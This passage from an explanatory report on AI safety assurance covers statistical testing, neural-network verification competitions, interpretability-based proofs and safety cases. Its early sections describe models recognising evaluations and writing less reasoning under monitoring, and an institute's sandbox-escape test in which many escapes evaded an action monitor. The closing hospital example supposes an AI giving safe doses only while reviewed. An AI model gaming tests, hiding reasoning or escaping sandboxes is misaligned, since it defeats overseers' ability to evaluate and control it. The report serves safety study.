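The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the three million cases are 3,000 cases, each reworded a thousand times, they may support a limit of only one in 1,000. The tests must also resemble real use, just as conformal prediction requires new questions to resemble the old ones.

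### Models that suspect a test

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test and behave well only then, in which case the test does not resemble real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In 96 percent of episodes in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

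A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would in use. In the worst case, though, it behaves perfectly whenever it considers this possibility. If it considered it in 96 percent of three million tests, only the other 120,000 would provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases would be one in 40,000 instead of one in a million.

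Testers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's work, that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

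### Finding wrong assumptions

A test can reveal false assumptions in a proof that the proof itself cannot, because the test runs the real system, including the parts nobody thought to describe. For example, a developer might assume that a monitor will detect an agent's attempts to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works. AISI tested this assumption by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning.

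In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These percentages exclude episodes in which the model refused to try, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the tests do not show how often the model would escape in normal use. They do show that the developer's assumption would be wrong.

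Testing also doesn't require a formal specification. A nurse can recognise a cruel or dangerous reply without being able to define one, and may notice a kind of harm the designers never considered. But testing is better at finding faults than at showing that none exist, and finding a rare fault may take more tests than anyone can practically run.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Verification after training can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network receives one number, x, which is the difference between a patient's temperature and normal. It lies between −1 and 1 degree. The network has two neurons and adds their outputs to get an alarm score, y:

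h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero are called ReLUs, and many networks use them. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method carries a range through each layer. Since x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

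One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the limit.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1,

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add these, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. The lines work where the ranges failed because the lines show how both neurons depend on the same input.

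In a larger network, a verifier repeats such calculations layer by layer, and small overestimates can grow. Treating a neuron's on and off cases separately, called splitting, can remove them, but 300 neurons that may each be on or off have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The best tools therefore use lines to compute bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose.

### What the latest competition verified

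Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182. The following table shows its results on some of the networks:

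| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Planning the flow of power in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying messages to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

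Some of these properties would matter to an engineer, such as the guarantee that a network's plan for the power grid never exceeds the limits on power lines by more than a set amount, for any demand close to a known case. Most of the others concern small changes to one input, such as whether slightly altering a photograph can change its label. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a large network can be easy to verify if the changes are small enough. Some of the problems for the largest network involved changing only a single pixel.

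The chatbot problems show how narrow a result can be. A separate language model turns each message into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. The verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for a message and several rewordings of it. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but proofs remain hard to get. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 83.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove that its answer stayed correct under all such changes for 66 percent. A network of the same design trained to resist changes four times as large classified only 57 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

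Researchers have also tried to verify small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes bounds on the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, when its internal representation of the input changes very slightly. The method first gave some false certificates. Doubling an error margin removed them in tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but also cut the success rate at one size of change from 54 to 40 percent. The doubled margin is justified by testing, so it gives weaker evidence than a proof would. The tests used 150 separate samples, so by the rule of three they are compatible with an error rate of up to 2 percent.

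The competition's tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one tool, 58 from another and one from the winner. The runner-up, which two researchers built with Claude in two months, had none. The tools usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail by a tiny amount when computed. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to supply proofs that a simpler program could check.

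### Proofs based on understanding a network

People want to know more about a model than how it responds to small changes to one input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's parameters how it solves a problem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs.

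Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets the most. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, so 40 gets far more attention than 30.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. Gross and colleagues compared this with 101 other proof strategies, most of which used more of the explanation to do less work. These are the averages for three of them:

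| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. It works because these networks combine numbers in such a way that a network that is right about certain simpler inputs must also be right about a more complicated one. The third proof saves much less additional work and gives a far weaker result. Even that result depends on an algebraic step that separates an average from the variation around it. Without that step, the proof establishes an accuracy of only 35 percent.

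Unexplained details in the network cause most of the loss. Suppose 100 of them each add an error between −1 and 1. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 6 of zero. A proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine must allow for a total as large as 100. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound when several parts of a network act in sequence, and they consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

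*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the same method. The paper treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Grading explanations may be the method's best use, because a complete explanation of a large model seems far off.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete explanation of a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned aims that a model does not state. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier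 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that change, cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Partial explanations can help testers, but they do not support a proof about the whole model.

### Limits that apply to every verifier

Some limits would remain even with much better tools. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

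To see why, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever prints a certain password. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It still allows people to write a program together with its proof, or to reject every program that arrives without one. It also allows verification of a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs on a real computer. The theorem matters more for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

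Time limits what can be verified about a single network. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one if it existed would also solve a huge range of other hard problems quickly.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test this condition:

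max(0, c − a − b)

The neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can have one such neuron for each condition, and others to ensure that every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether all the conditions can hold at once therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

No known method solves all such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, though this does not imply that the time must grow exponentially. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. The competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one.

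Filters outside a model also have limits. Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Combining the methods in a safety case

The methods differ in what they cost and how they tend to fail:

| Method | Main cost | What it covers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Judging the results | The whole system, in situations like the tests | A rare error, a new situation or a model that recognises tests |
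| Verification after training | Computing time | Every input in a stated range, for one property of one network | Bounds that are too loose, or a real input outside the range |
| Guarantee by design | Writing specifications or models, and losing some useful outputs | Whatever the guarantee states, for as long as its assumptions hold | A wrong specification, world model or trusted source |

When a developer retrains a model, earlier tests and proofs about its network may no longer apply, but a proof about a separate filter still holds because the filter has not changed.

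Engineers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to propose drug doses, with a chance of serious harm below 1 in 5,000 per order. Its safety case might consider three ways in which harm could happen:

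- **The dose is above the legal maximum for the patient's weight.** A filter blocks such orders, and a machine-checked proof shows that it always does so if the weight and the table of maximum doses are correct.
- **The weight is wrong.** Staff compare 300,000 randomly chosen records with fresh measurements and find no serious mistakes, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000.
- **The dose is within the maximum but still harmful.** Pharmacists review 30,000 proposals and find no serious errors, which gives a limit of 1 in 10,000.

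By the union bound, the total risk is at most 11 in 100,000, or about 1 in 9,000, if the table of maximum doses is correct. Each of the two limits from testing has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the hospital can be at least 90 percent confident in the total, compared with at least 95 percent for each limit.

Verification after training could support the second claim. If a small network reads patients' weights from scanned forms, a verifier might prove that faint marks on certain forms cannot change the digits it reads. Testing can also support the first claim, because the proof depends on the table of maximum doses. Testers could try to get an excessive dose past the filter, and might find that somebody entered one drug's maximum in milligrams instead of micrograms.

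Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the third claim, and it is also the claim most vulnerable to a model that recognises tests. If the AI proposed safe doses only while pharmacists were reviewing them, the limit of 1 in 10,000 could be far too low. The filter would still block every dose above the maximum, so the hospital has good reason to set the maximums carefully.
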